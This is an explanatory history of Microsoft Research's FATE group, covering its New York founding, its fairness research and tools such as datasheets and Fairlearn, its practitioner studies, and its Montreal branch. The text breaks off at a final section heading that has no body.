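# The Microsoft Research FATE group: a history from its founding to 2026

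## How the group began in New York, 2014–2017

FATE (Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics in AI) is a group at Microsoft Research whose computer scientists and social scientists study how artificial intelligence affects the people who use it or are subject to its decisions. Kate Crawford, Hanna Wallach and Fernando Diaz founded the group in New York in the mid-2010s. Microsoft added a branch in Montreal in 2018, and in the 2020s the group moved towards generative AI, such as large language models.

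The New York lab was young when the group formed. Microsoft Research held a fifth-anniversary event for the lab on 10 May 2017, which implies that it opened in 2012 (Microsoft Research, 2017). On the Microsoft Research podcast, Crawford said the lab had four groups: machine learning, computational social science (the study of social patterns in large data sets), algorithmic economics, and FATE (Microsoft Research, 2018).

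### Two communities in one company

Wallach came from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data. In 2014 researchers in that field began a workshop series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (FAT/ML). Wallach gave an invited talk at the 2014 workshop, which was held at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Wallach warned that a big data set may contain many smaller ones for which "average-case statistical patterns may not hold". A model can be right about most people in the data but wrong about a small group, and a single accuracy figure will not show the failure.

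Crawford, by contrast, came from the Social Media Collective, a group of social scientists at Microsoft Research that takes advanced PhD students as interns every summer. The collective's blog also carried FATE's first advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher, titled *FATE postdoctoral position opens at MSR NYC*. Diaz, a computer scientist who designs search engines, music recommendation services and crisis response platforms, fits neither description neatly.

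Crawford, one of the founders, explained why they had formed the group a few years later, on the 2018 podcast, which was an employer's programme. Crawford said the founders saw early on that there would be real concerns about whether large-scale decision-making systems produced fair results, and that they wanted more thought about who answers for such decisions. They used "ethics", a word Crawford admitted can mean almost anything, to mean looking at how technologies affect people in criminal justice, education or healthcare.

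They took a *sociotechnical* approach, which considers a technical system together with the people and institutions that build it, use it and are affected by it. Crawford's example was COMPAS, a program trained on historical crime data to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Police in the United States have long stopped and arrested people of colour and people in poor neighbourhoods more often than others, so those groups are over-represented in the records. An engineer who only checked the program's scores against arrest records could miss this bias. Adjusting the algorithm does not change how the records were produced, which is why Crawford told Microsoft Research that bias has "no quick technical fix" and that engineers should work with people who know the relevant field.

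### Dating the group

Microsoft does not give a founding date for the group. The start date field is empty in the site record behind the group's web page.

In an interview published on 28 February 2018, Crawford first said that FATE was "coming into its third year", which, taken literally, puts its start two years earlier, in early 2016. Later in the conversation Crawford called it three years old, which points to early 2015. People round such numbers when speaking, so we can only date the start to about 2015 or early 2016 from these remarks.

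The earliest written record of joint work is a Microsoft Research project page, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), which gives an establishment date of 18 February 2016 and lists three people: Crawford, Wallach and Sarah Bird, a computer scientist. The site record shows that Microsoft Research created the page on 16 June, so someone added the February date retrospectively. The record does not link the project to a research group, but this is little evidence that FATE did not yet exist, because the link was still missing when Microsoft edited the record in June 2017, by which time the group certainly existed.

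The name FATE can be firmly dated to March 2017. The site record for Microsoft Research's *FATE* (2017) shows that the company created the group's page on 20 March, and the first postdoc advertisement, with a deadline of 3 April, went out the same month. At the lab's anniversary party in May, Crawford moderated the panel in a session titled "Ethical Machines: Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency". The public record therefore supports dating FATE to either 2016, the year of the first project and paper, or 2017, when the name went on the website.

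One hint that the name was older is an undated World Economic Forum biography, *Kate Crawford*, which calls Crawford a co-founder of "the Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Ethics group (FATE)". It also lists posts at MIT's Center for Civic Media and NYU's Information Law Institute, as does re:publica's *Kate Crawford*, a biography that the Berlin conference printed in 2016. By the time Packt Hub, a technology publisher's site, wrote up a talk that Crawford gave in December 2017, Crawford had a different title at NYU. The Forum's text therefore probably dates from around 2016, but biographies often stay in use after the jobs they list have ended, so this evidence isn't conclusive. Most likely, the founders were working as a group by early 2016 and had settled on the name some time before March 2017.

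Jennifer Chayes, who ran the New York, New England and Montreal labs, said data scientists should build fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics into their algorithms. Stanford Engineering's *Jennifer Chayes* adds that FATE "became the name of a group" in one of those labs, but gives no date.

### The first members

Crawford's interview and a 2018 Microsoft Research announcement name the same three founders. O'Reilly's 2019 speaker biography, *Sarah Bird*, also describes Bird as "one of the founding researchers". Bird's name on the February 2016 project page makes that plausible. The accounts could both be right if Bird worked with the group from the start but did not help set it up.

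Diaz probably left Microsoft around the turn of 2016 to 2017. Diaz was still on the programme of Microsoft's Faculty Summit in 2016 (Microsoft Research, 2016). In November 2016 the FAT/ML organisers posted the slides for the group's first paper, *Exploring or Exploiting?* by Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), which list all five authors under Microsoft: Bird, Solon Barocas, Crawford, Diaz and Wallach. The advertisement of March 2017 leaves Diaz out. The departure date is only a best guess, because slides sometimes give the affiliation an author had when the work was done. Diaz had probably joined Spotify by March 2017, and was its director of research in New York until returning to Microsoft in 2018.

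Barocas, the new name in the group, studies the ethics and policy of AI, especially fairness in machine learning. According to Data & Society's *Solon Barocas*, he also co-founded the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now the main academic meeting on the subject. He posted the advertisement, Microsoft Research's *Postdoctoral Researcher position with the Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics (FATE) group*, to a mailing list for internet researchers. It lists the group's members as Crawford, Wallach and Barocas.

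The advertisement is also the best early evidence of the kind of group they wanted. The job was for one year from July 2017, and the postdoc would set their own research agenda. Candidates could come from a technical field such as machine learning or natural language processing, or from anthropology, media studies, sociology or science and technology studies. Each had to explain in about a page how their research related to fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics.

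In a February 2018 interview with Microsoft Research, Crawford said of the group that "it's just four of us", but did not name the four. Crawford and Wallach were two of them, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had come as a postdoc, was very likely another. It is less clear whether Barocas was included, because Crawford described him in the same interview as being "at Cornell". Microsoft product teams came to Crawford and Wallach with concerns about discriminatory outputs or the data behind a system, and members of the group also spoke to the European Commission and the United Nations.

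### Experiments on drivers

The group's first project concerned experiments that software runs on its own users. Web companies had long compared two versions of a page by showing each to different visitors, with a person designing the versions and deciding when to stop. Bird and colleagues were interested in *autonomous* experimentation, in which an algorithm keeps choosing what to try next, and on whom. They considered the ethical questions urgent because these bear on critical infrastructure that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. They also thought the risks had received too little attention, even though trials of these techniques were already running on a massive scale.

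A navigation app, for example, is meant to send each driver along the fastest road, but it has travel times only for roads that drivers have recently used. It can *exploit* this data by sending everyone along the road with the best record, or *explore* by sending some drivers down a road it has less data on. If it never explores, it may never detect that the other road is faster. If it does explore, the driver on the unfamiliar road may lose ten minutes, while the benefit goes to later drivers.

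Crawford said the app also splits drivers up because the road would jam if everyone going from uptown to downtown Manhattan got the same directions. Some drivers will therefore always get the slower route. This hardly matters on an ordinary commute, but Crawford worried about a parent who is driving a sick child to hospital and has no way to tell the app not to experiment on that trip. A fitness app that tests which messages make people jog more raises the same problem for a user with a heart condition.

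For their workshop talk, Bird and colleagues set out three tests: respect for persons, which they explained as protecting users' autonomy; beneficence, or minimising the risk to users; and justice, a fair distribution of that risk. These principles come from the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement on the ethics of research with human subjects. The navigation app does poorly on the first test because most drivers don't know that an experiment is under way, so they can't agree to it or refuse. Crawford wanted more research on consent and on ways for users to signal their circumstances, but neither Crawford nor the paper had a ready design. One question listed in the paper's abstract is why these systems resist "some common mitigations". An obvious candidate, an opt-out button, would help the parent on the way to hospital but leave the exploring to drivers who didn't know the button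 existed.

The third test, justice, turned out to have some mathematics in it. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, took up the concern about driving directions and asked whether one group of users can make the service worse for another merely by being there. All four authors did the work at Microsoft's New York lab. Their toy example has two bridges to one destination, and the app does not know which is faster:

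- 95% of drivers, the majority, can reach only the top bridge.
- The other 5% are the minority. Of these, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge, and the remaining 5% can choose either.

The app follows a standard rule called "optimism under uncertainty" and rates an option more favorably the less data it has on that option. With everyone on the road, the app soon has plenty of data on the top bridge and little on the bottom one, so it tends to send a minority driver who has a choice over the bottom bridge to collect data. If the top bridge is faster, the driver loses time. This would not have happened with only the minority on the road, because most of the data would then be on the bottom bridge and the app would try the top one.

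The paper measures the harm as *regret*, the total gap in reward between the best choices and the app's choices. Drivers with a choice are 5% of 5% of the total, or one in 400. The paper sets the difference between the bridges at 1/√T, where T is the number of drivers, which is small enough to be hard to detect. If the app sends most of the drivers with a choice the wrong way, their total regret is around (T/400) × (1/√T) = √T/400, which grows as more people use the app. If only the minority uses the app, total regret stays below a fixed constant.

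The majority's presence can also help the minority, as it does when the bottom bridge is the faster one. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can get the better of the two outcomes in every case, because it cannot reliably tell the two situations apart from the data. They also found that when users' circumstances vary enough, an app that always picks what currently looks best, without deliberately exploring, learns nearly as well as any other, and the harm to the minority almost disappears. The proof does not establish whether real traffic is varied enough.

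*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) cites the workshop paper when arguing that letting a system learn by trial and error among the public is as risky as releasing an untested one, with self-driving cars as the example. Microsoft Research still listed "large-scale experimentation" among FATE's research topics in 2018, but the group's current page does not.

### "The Trouble with Bias"

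In December 2017 Crawford gave a keynote, "The Trouble with Bias", at NIPS, where Wallach had given her talk three years earlier. Nearly 8,000 researchers attended the conference in Long Beach, California. WIRED's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience* noted that Crawford's talk contained "nary an equation". The talk popularized a distinction between two kinds of harm.

*Allocative harm* occurs when a system withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan, a job or bail. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reported Crawford's hypothetical example of a bank whose software keeps turning down women who apply for mortgages. *Representational harm* occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, even if it withholds nothing. In 2015, Google's photo service labelled some Black people as gorillas. A definition of bias that covered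 only allocation would have missed this harm, because the labels didn't deny anyone a loan or a job.

Crawford developed the distinction with Barocas, Wallach and Aaron Shapiro, then at the University of Pennsylvania, and lists a 2017 conference paper on it with them. They had reviewed the computer science literature on bias and found that it dealt mainly with allocation, probably because allocative harm is much easier to measure. A loan decision happens at a definite moment and leaves a record, so a researcher can count refusals and compare groups. Representational harm works slowly, on attitudes and beliefs. The keynote divided it into five kinds, which Packt Hub recorded but mislabelled as types of allocative harm: stereotyping; failures of recognition, such as a camera that takes Asian faces to be blinking; denigration; under-representation; and "ex-nomination", in which a dominant group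 goes unnamed because it is treated as the norm.

In practice the two kinds of harm overlap. Crawford cited a 2013 study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that searching for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The association is demeaning, and it may also keep an applicant from getting a job if an employer searches for their name. Crawford argued that the association would be harmful even if no employer ever saw it.

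Crawford doubted the usual fix of removing the offending word associations or rebalancing the results, which she called "scrubbing to neutral" in the talk. Google had done something like this after its image search for "CEO" returned almost only men. But someone has to decide which result is neutral. Pictures that match the current share of women among company heads perpetuate past discrimination, while showing women in half of them depicts a business world that does not yet exist and that an engineer has chosen for everyone.

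## Fairness research and tools from the New York group, 2018–2021

In early 2018, around the time Crawford said that bias had no quick technical fix, her colleagues in the New York lab were finishing a technical method for making automated decisions fairer. Over the next four years, members of the group built tools and interviewed the people meant to use them.

### From four members to seven

Microsoft Research listed seven FATE members in New York in a postdoc advertisement with a deadline of 15 December 2021. Crawford had counted four in February 2018. Barocas, Crawford and Wallach had also appeared in the 2017 advertisement, and the new names were Alexandra Chouldechova, Hal Daumé, Miro Dudík and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan. The 2021 advertisement doesn't include joining dates, but Daumé, Dudík and Wortman Vaughan were publishing with Wallach from the New York lab in 2018, so much of the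 growth probably came from people who already worked there.

The group's researchers came from several fields, and Wallach had worked in more than one. In *Fairness in Machine Learning with Hanna Wallach*, a TWIML interview from a podcast series that Microsoft sponsored, Wallach described a PhD on statistical models of text, followed by years of work with political scientists on government transparency. Dudík and Daumé came from machine learning, and Wortman Vaughan combined machine learning with studies of how people use machine learning systems. Chouldechova, a statistician, had worked on programs that predict reoffending. Barocas had written in a law journal about big data and discrimination, and Crawford brought social science.

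The 2021 postdoc position could last two years, compared with one year in 2017, and was open to candidates from law or human-computer interaction as well as computer science. Michael Madaio, one of the postdocs, had a PhD in human-computer interaction from Carnegie Mellon, according to the Radical AI interview programme *Checklists and Principles and Values, Oh My!*

### Datasheets for data sets

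Timnit Gebru did much of the work on the group's best-known proposal while at Microsoft, and had moved to Google by January 2020. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. They wanted the makers of a data set to do the same, and wrote questions in seven groups that follow its life:

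- **Motivation:** who created the data set, who paid for it, and for what purpose?
- **Composition:** what does it contain, and which groups of people appear in what proportions?
- **Collection:** did the people in it consent, and can they withdraw?
- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what did the makers change, and did they keep the raw data?
- **Uses:** are there tasks for which nobody should use it?
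- **Distribution:** who can get it, and under what licence?
- **Maintenance:** who corrects errors, and how will users hear about them?

As a trial, they filled in a sheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 collection of news photographs for testing face recognition. The collection has 13,233 images of 5,749 people, of whom 77.5% are male and 83.5% White. The people pictured did not consent. They warned in the sheet that the software used to pick out the faces may make systematic errors by race or gender. Several answers are "Unknown", including the one on ethical review. A developer who read the sheet would know that a high score on the collection mostly reflects performance on men and White people.

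The example datasheet's answer about possible harms is also weak. It describes the risk as minimal because the photographs were already public, but two lines later the datasheet advises against using them for law enforcement. Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets as proof of anything, and a careless answer can go unchallenged.

The researchers tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when they were in a separate section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. After advice from outside lawyers, they also substituted factual questions for those that asked directly about compliance with regulations.

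By January 2020, according to "Datasheets for Datasets", Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets internally. Google researchers had adapted the idea into "model cards", which document trained models, and IBM researchers into "factsheets" for AI services. The paper does not report how many datasheets the companies' teams completed. It acknowledges that datasheets take time to write and may expose a company to legal risk.

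### Fair classification as a game

A bank that learns from a datasheet that its model was trained on skewed data still has to decide what to do. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) offered a method for yes-or-no decisions that works as a wrapper around almost any learning algorithm. Four of the five authors worked at Microsoft's New York lab, and Alina Beygelzimer was at Yahoo.

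The user first picks a definition of fairness. Under *demographic parity*, every group has the same approval rate. Under *equalized odds*, the rates need to match only among people with the same true outcome, such as those who would repay a loan.

Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B. The groups are the same size, so the overall rate is 50%. The bank chooses demographic parity and permits a gap of 5 points. The method compares each group with the overall rate, which gives four constraints:

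- A's rate minus the overall rate must be at most 0.05. It is 0.10, so the model breaks this constraint.
- The overall rate minus A's rate must be at most 0.05. It is −0.10, which is fine.
- B's rate minus the overall rate must be at most 0.05. It is −0.10, which is fine.
- The overall rate minus B's rate must be at most 0.05. It is 0.10, so the model breaks this constraint too.

A model that approved 55% of A and 45% of B would pass, although the groups would be 10 points apart. If the bank wants them within 5 points of each other, it has to set the limit at 2.5 points, which allows 52.5% and 47.5%.

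The constraints are *linear*: each one only adds and subtracts averages and compares the result with a fixed number. Because of this, Agarwal and colleagues could turn the problem into a game between two players with a single score:

score = error rate + the sum, over the four constraints, of λ × (gap − 0.05)

Here λ ("lambda") is the penalty attached to a constraint. The first player, the learner, picks a model to minimize the score. The second player sets the penalties, up to a fixed total, to maximize the score, and so puts them on the constraints the learner is breaking.

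In the first round the four penalties are equal and cancel out, so the learner trains on the data as they are and arrives at the 60/40 model. The second player then shifts weight to the two broken constraints. Say that each of these now carries a penalty 0.1 higher than its opposite. Each group is half of the applicants, so this works out at 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 per person: approving someone in A costs an extra 0.2, and approving someone in B costs 0.2 less. An ordinary mistake costs 1. The learner can take all this into account by giving the past applicants in its training data different weights:

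| Past applicant | Right answer | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | Approve | 0.8 |
| Group A, defaulted | Refuse | 1.2 |
| Group B, repaid | Approve | 1.2 |
| Group B, defaulted | Refuse | 0.8 |

The bank's usual algorithm now trains again on the reweighted data. Its input doesn't include the fairness rule, only a list of which mistakes matter more. The new model will tend to approve fewer people in A and more in B. If the gap is still too wide, the penalties rise and the algorithm trains once more; if the gap is narrower than necessary, they fall. A penalty above 0.5 reverses the answer treated as correct for some applicants. The rounds stop when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by changing strategy.

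The result is a mixture of the models from all the rounds. If half of them approve at 60/40 and the other half at 50/50, drawing one at random for each applicant gives 55/45 on average. Mixing can give a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than any single model, but two identical applicants can get different answers, which a bank would struggle to explain to the one it refused. For users who want one fixed model, the paper suggests trying a grid of penalties and picking the best result, though this becomes too slow with more than a few groups.

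Agarwal and colleagues proved that the mixture's error rate is close to the lowest possible under the constraints. For new applicants, the constraints hold only within a margin. For most kinds of model, a group's margin shrinks with the square root of its number of examples, so a group with a hundredth of the data has a margin about ten times as wide. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the small groups that Wallach had warned about in 2014.

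They tested the method on four data sets, covering incomes, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, and it generally matched or beat three older techniques. Almost all the techniques removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was on the Dutch census data on occupations. The method needs data on each person's group during training but, unlike one of the older techniques, not when making a decision. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) extended the method from yes-or-no answers to numerical predictions.

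Decisions can meet either definition of fairness and still be bad. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, a bank could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in group A and at random in group B. Equalized odds rules this out, but it relies on the recorded outcomes being correct. The reoffending data came from COMPAS, the program Crawford had used to show that arrest records reflect where the police look. If those records are biased, a model can satisfy equalized odds when tested against them and still be unfair to the people they describe.

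### Fairlearn

The 2018 paper linked to code in a Microsoft repository named "fairlearn". The project had begun in May 2018 and grew into an open-source Python toolkit. Sarah Bird, Dudík, Wallach and six others described it in a Microsoft technical report in 2020. In 2021 Fairlearn moved to independent governance.

The toolkit described in *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) splits a model's results by group, so that a user can compare, say, error rates for women and men. It also includes methods meant to reduce the differences. One is the reductions method, which the toolkit calls ExponentiatedGradient. Others alter the data before training or set a different cut-off for each group afterwards.

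By March 2023, Fairlearn was an actively developed community project. Three of its six maintainers worked at Microsoft, and a fourth, Madaio, had left Microsoft for Google. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) still describes it as a usable option for hiring and education. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026), a theoretical study of fairness, cites both the toolkit and the reductions paper.

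### Asking the people who build products

Critics object that toolkits like Fairlearn turn fairness into a technical matter, where a team runs the code and closes the gap between groups without asking whether the system should exist. We can test this objection against what product teams told members of the group in two studies.

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 large companies. Kenneth Holstein, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, started the project as a summer intern at Microsoft Research. After six short interviews with product managers, the researchers held longer ones with 29 people in various jobs. They asked each to recall a fairness problem and imagine a magical oracle that could answer any question about it, so that people would describe what they needed, not just what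 they thought was available. They then surveyed 267 practitioners anonymously to check how common the answers were.

Most of the teams tried first to improve their data, while researchers had concentrated on fixing algorithms and treated the data as given. Of the survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data. Many teams could not use the published methods because they did not know their users' race or gender. Companies that make software for American schools, for example, are usually not allowed to collect this information about individual pupils. The reductions method needs this information for training.

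Other problems did not fit mathematical definitions of fairness. A team working on image captions found its software labelling female doctors as nurses, and solved this by replacing both words with "healthcare professional", a fix that no constraint on approval rates would have suggested. A web search team tried to change its results for "CEO", which were mostly white men, and found that many users thought it unethical for the company to manipulate the results. A product manager now had to deal with the dilemma Crawford had described in her keynote.

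Teams also lacked time and authority. Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, and 36% said it gave none. The problem may be worse than these figures suggest, because Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and sought out teams that had already had bad press, so their interviewees were probably unusually motivated.

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) studied the organisational side of AI fairness in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Fourteen were interviewed, and 38 attended workshops where they stuck notes on a draft checklist, marked which items would be easy or hard, and reacted to storyboards of a team using it.

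They found that fairness work mostly depended on individuals who cared about it and had no official process to support them. One participant described being "this annoying squeaky wheel", and others feared for their careers. Many participants thought a checklist would help because it would make raising a concern part of the job. But they also worried that colleagues would tick the boxes and do nothing more, as some had seen happen with software security. The final checklist therefore has no passing score. Teams using it are meant to "scrutinize" a system's purpose for possible harms before they build it, and to seek the views of affected people at every stage.

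A general-purpose checklist can be too vague to be useful. In a follow-up, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how practitioners adapt a checklist to their own product.

The two studies support much of the objection. A team that has Fairlearn but lacks demographic data, time and support from managers will not get far, and a team building a chatbot may have no suitable metric to equalise. But Dudík and Wallach, who worked on Fairlearn, also helped to document these problems in the Holstein study, and the toolkit's documentation now teaches users about social context alongside the code. Weerts and colleagues write that nobody can guarantee a fair system and that it is sometimes right not to deploy a system at all. It is harder to know whether users absorb this advice. Neither study measured whether a toolkit or a checklist made any product fairer.

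### Criticising the employer

Holstein's interviewees worked at companies that the paper does not name. *Gender Shades*, by contrast, named Microsoft. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type. They ran the tests in April and May 2017. These are the shares of faces that each program got wrong:

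| Software | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's product was almost 94% accurate overall, but it misclassified one darker-skinned woman in five. Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs from some countries were to blame by looking at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and skin types varied most. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. Microsoft responded that it had already taken steps to improve the technology, according to a news report reposted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New study reveals racial bias in facial recognition software*.

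*Gender Shades* lists Gebru's affiliation as Microsoft Research in New York, so a Microsoft employee could publish an unflattering audit of a Microsoft product. But the audit began outside FATE, as Joy Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT in 2016, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems* credits it to researchers from MIT and Stanford. The audit is therefore better evidence that Microsoft tolerated criticism than that FATE looked for faults in Microsoft's products.

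The group's own writing was a little more reserved. *Datasheets for Datasets* cites the audit as a study of "three commercial gender classifiers" without naming the companies, but names Amazon in the same sentence for its abandoned hiring tool. Wallach did much the same in the TWIML interview. The omission may have been only for brevity, but it is also the tact one would expect from employees of one of the three companies.

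The legal scholar Yochai Benkler argued in *Nature* in 2019 that companies should not have the power to frame research on how their own systems affect society. That concern would apply to FATE even if Microsoft never blocked a paper, because the company decides whom to hire and how long to fund them. Madaio and colleagues themselves warned of "ethics washing", a public commitment to ethics without concrete action, and said that narrow technical fixes can contribute to it.

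The main argument for doing fairness research inside a company is that it gives researchers access to product teams. Many of the people Holstein and colleagues approached were afraid of leaks to the press, and some distrusted researchers who had built careers on criticising companies from outside. They agreed to talk only after the researchers promised them anonymity and a chance to review their quotes. Those promises made it possible to learn how rarely product teams had time for fairness, but they also prevent readers from knowing which findings were about Microsoft.

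Microsoft's 2021 advertisement offered postdocs their own research agenda and "an open publications policy", though an employer can end such a policy. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

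## The Montreal branch, 2018–2026

The 2021 advertisement also named four researchers in a second FATE group, in Montreal. Microsoft began its research in the city in January 2017 by buying Maluuba, a start-up that worked on deep learning, the kind of machine learning that trains large neural networks. *Microsoft Expands Artificial Intelligence Footprint in Montreal* (Darrow, 2017) reported that Maluuba's founders chose the city to be near one of their advisers, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who ran the research institute now known as Mila.

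Days after the purchase, Microsoft announced that it would double its Montreal team from 40 people to 80. In January 2018 it again announced plans to double the lab, this time to as many as 75 technical experts within two years, and named Geoffrey Gordon, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, as the lab's director. The new target implies a starting size of fewer than 40, so either the first plan had made little progress or it had counted non-technical staff. That September, Microsoft (2018) announced that the lab would move across the street from Mila and have three times the space.

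### A second group under Diaz

Microsoft Research announced the branch in June 2018. Diaz, one of the New York founders, would lead it. Diaz said that Montreal had some of the strongest AI researchers, which made it the best place to study the effects of AI on society "from a technical perspective". Diaz also planned to bring in other disciplines, which the work needed. Jennifer Chayes, who oversaw the lab, gave the branch a task for each letter of FATE: fairer data sets and algorithms, accountability for what they produce, output that people can interpret, and ethical questions about AI and society.

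Diaz was more concrete in an interview for BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft hires former Spotify researcher to head Montreal AI group* (2018). He wanted to know how well Bing, Microsoft's search engine, worked for different demographic groups. A gap between groups would suggest bias that Microsoft should try to fix.

The announcement was publicity, and it did not mention the competition for staff. BNN Bloomberg noted that Google had opened a Montreal lab in 2016 and that Facebook and Samsung followed a year later. A group that studied ethics may have helped Microsoft attract people who could choose among several employers, though nobody at the company gave this as a reason.

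Luke Stark joined as a postdoc that summer. Quartz describes him as a media historian who works on the connected histories of AI and behavioural science, a background closer to Crawford's than to Diaz's. Stark was second author on the 2020 checklist study, so that project drew on both labs.

Alexandra Olteanu was a founding member of the Montreal team, according to Mila's *Alexandra Olteanu*, which does not give a joining date. Olteanu studies social behaviour with computational methods and previously held a fellowship at IBM, according to Microsoft Research's *Alexandra Olteanu*.

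### Search engines and written text

An undated page by Microsoft Research gives the branch's agenda. Its projects at the time covered:

- software that writes text, and ways to discover what can go wrong with it
- toxic or otherwise objectionable behaviour, and addiction, in sociotechnical systems
- harms in information systems, such as search engines, that serve several parties with different interests

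The page lists the Bing, Office, Xbox and Turing product groups as close collaborators. Turing was Microsoft's programme for large language models. The company announced its first large Turing model in February 2020, so the page probably dates from that year or soon after.

The two groups' web pages describe slightly different aims. The Montreal page gives the purpose as aligning computer systems with "social good, justice, and fairness" and understanding their limits. The main FATE page, which Microsoft Research files under the New York lab, puts more emphasis on developing techniques that are "both innovative and responsible". It mentions other research groups at Microsoft but no products. This last difference is probably only in the wording, because product teams had been bringing their problems to Crawford and Wallach since at least 2018.

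The difference in subject matter was larger. Much of the New York group's work up to 2021 concerned decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or bail. The Montreal researchers studied systems such as search engines and programs that suggest the next sentence of an email. These systems don't usually deny people resources or opportunities, so the researchers dealt mostly with representational harm.

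### Who worked there

The 2021 advertisement listed Nicolas Le Roux, Q. Vera Liao, Olteanu and Koustuv Saha as the Montreal researchers, but not Diaz. The list was incomplete, since it also omitted Su Lin Blodgett, a postdoc there since 2020. But it was unlikely to omit the head of the group, so Diaz had very likely left by then. Diaz continued to work with former colleagues and co-authored the branch's 2025 paper on rigor in AI.

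Blodgett became the branch's most visible link with New York. As a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Blodgett interned at the New York lab with Barocas, Daumé and Wallach in the summer of 2019. Blodgett joined the Montreal lab as a postdoc in 2020 and was promoted to senior researcher in 2022 and principal researcher in September 2025. Blodgett's CV lists 23 full conference papers from 2021 onwards, 12 of which have a co-author who was in the New York group in 2021.

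Liao, too, wrote with New York colleagues. In October 2024, Microsoft Research was still listing new papers by Liao and Wortman Vaughan under the Montreal branch.

### What researchers mean by "bias"

*Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), the best-known paper to connect the two labs, came from the New York lab. Blodgett wrote it with Barocas, Daumé and Wallach before joining the Montreal branch. It grew out of Blodgett's internship; Blodgett lists two talks from 2019 with the same co-authors, both titled "Debunking Debiasing".

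They surveyed 146 papers on bias in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language. They searched the field's main archive for "bias" and "fairness", followed citations, and discarded papers that used "bias" in a purely statistical sense. They sorted each paper twice, once by the reason it gave for studying bias and once by what its technique measured or reduced.

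The papers' stated reasons often didn't match their techniques. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a reason, such as somebody losing a job because of biased software, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. A researcher might open with the danger to job applicants and then measure how closely a program associates "woman" with "nurse", without checking whether this changes who gets hired. Another 23 papers gave a vague reason or none.

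This looks like the opposite of what Crawford, Barocas and Wallach had found in 2017, when the literature on bias dealt mainly with allocation. Their review covered computer science more widely. NLP researchers usually have access to a language model but not to the hiring system that might use it, and they can measure word associations in an afternoon. That probably explains the mismatch better than carelessness does.

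The paper's main recommendation was that researchers should state which behaviour of a system is harmful, in what way, to whom, and why. One of its examples is African-American English, which Blodgett had studied on Twitter as a doctoral student. Programs that detect abusive posts tend to rate tweets in this dialect as more offensive than others. A paper that only reported a "racial bias" in the scores would leave the harm unclear. Following the recommendation, its authors would have to explain that:

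- the harmful behaviour is the higher score for inoffensive tweets
- the people harmed are speakers of the dialect
- they may lose posts or accounts, and the software treats their way of speaking as abusive
- this matters because people have long used the dialect as grounds for looking down on Black Americans

The remedy also depends on what the harm is. If it is the lost posts, a platform could have people review the model's decisions without changing the model. That review would come too late if the harm is that the software treats a dialect as abusive, because it would already have done so.

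Blodgett and colleagues also asked researchers to draw on work from outside NLP about language and social hierarchy, and to start from the experience of the people affected. An academic team with a conference deadline can add a paragraph on who is harmed much more easily than it can spend months with a community. The easier advice, to state who is harmed, caught on to some extent. In 2021 Blodgett helped write guidance on "bias statements" for authors submitting to a workshop on gender bias in NLP.

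The survey sorted papers by their motives, which takes judgement, and another team might have classified some of them differently. It criticised how researchers describe harm but did not test whether papers with clearer definitions led to better software.

### Stereotypes about salmon

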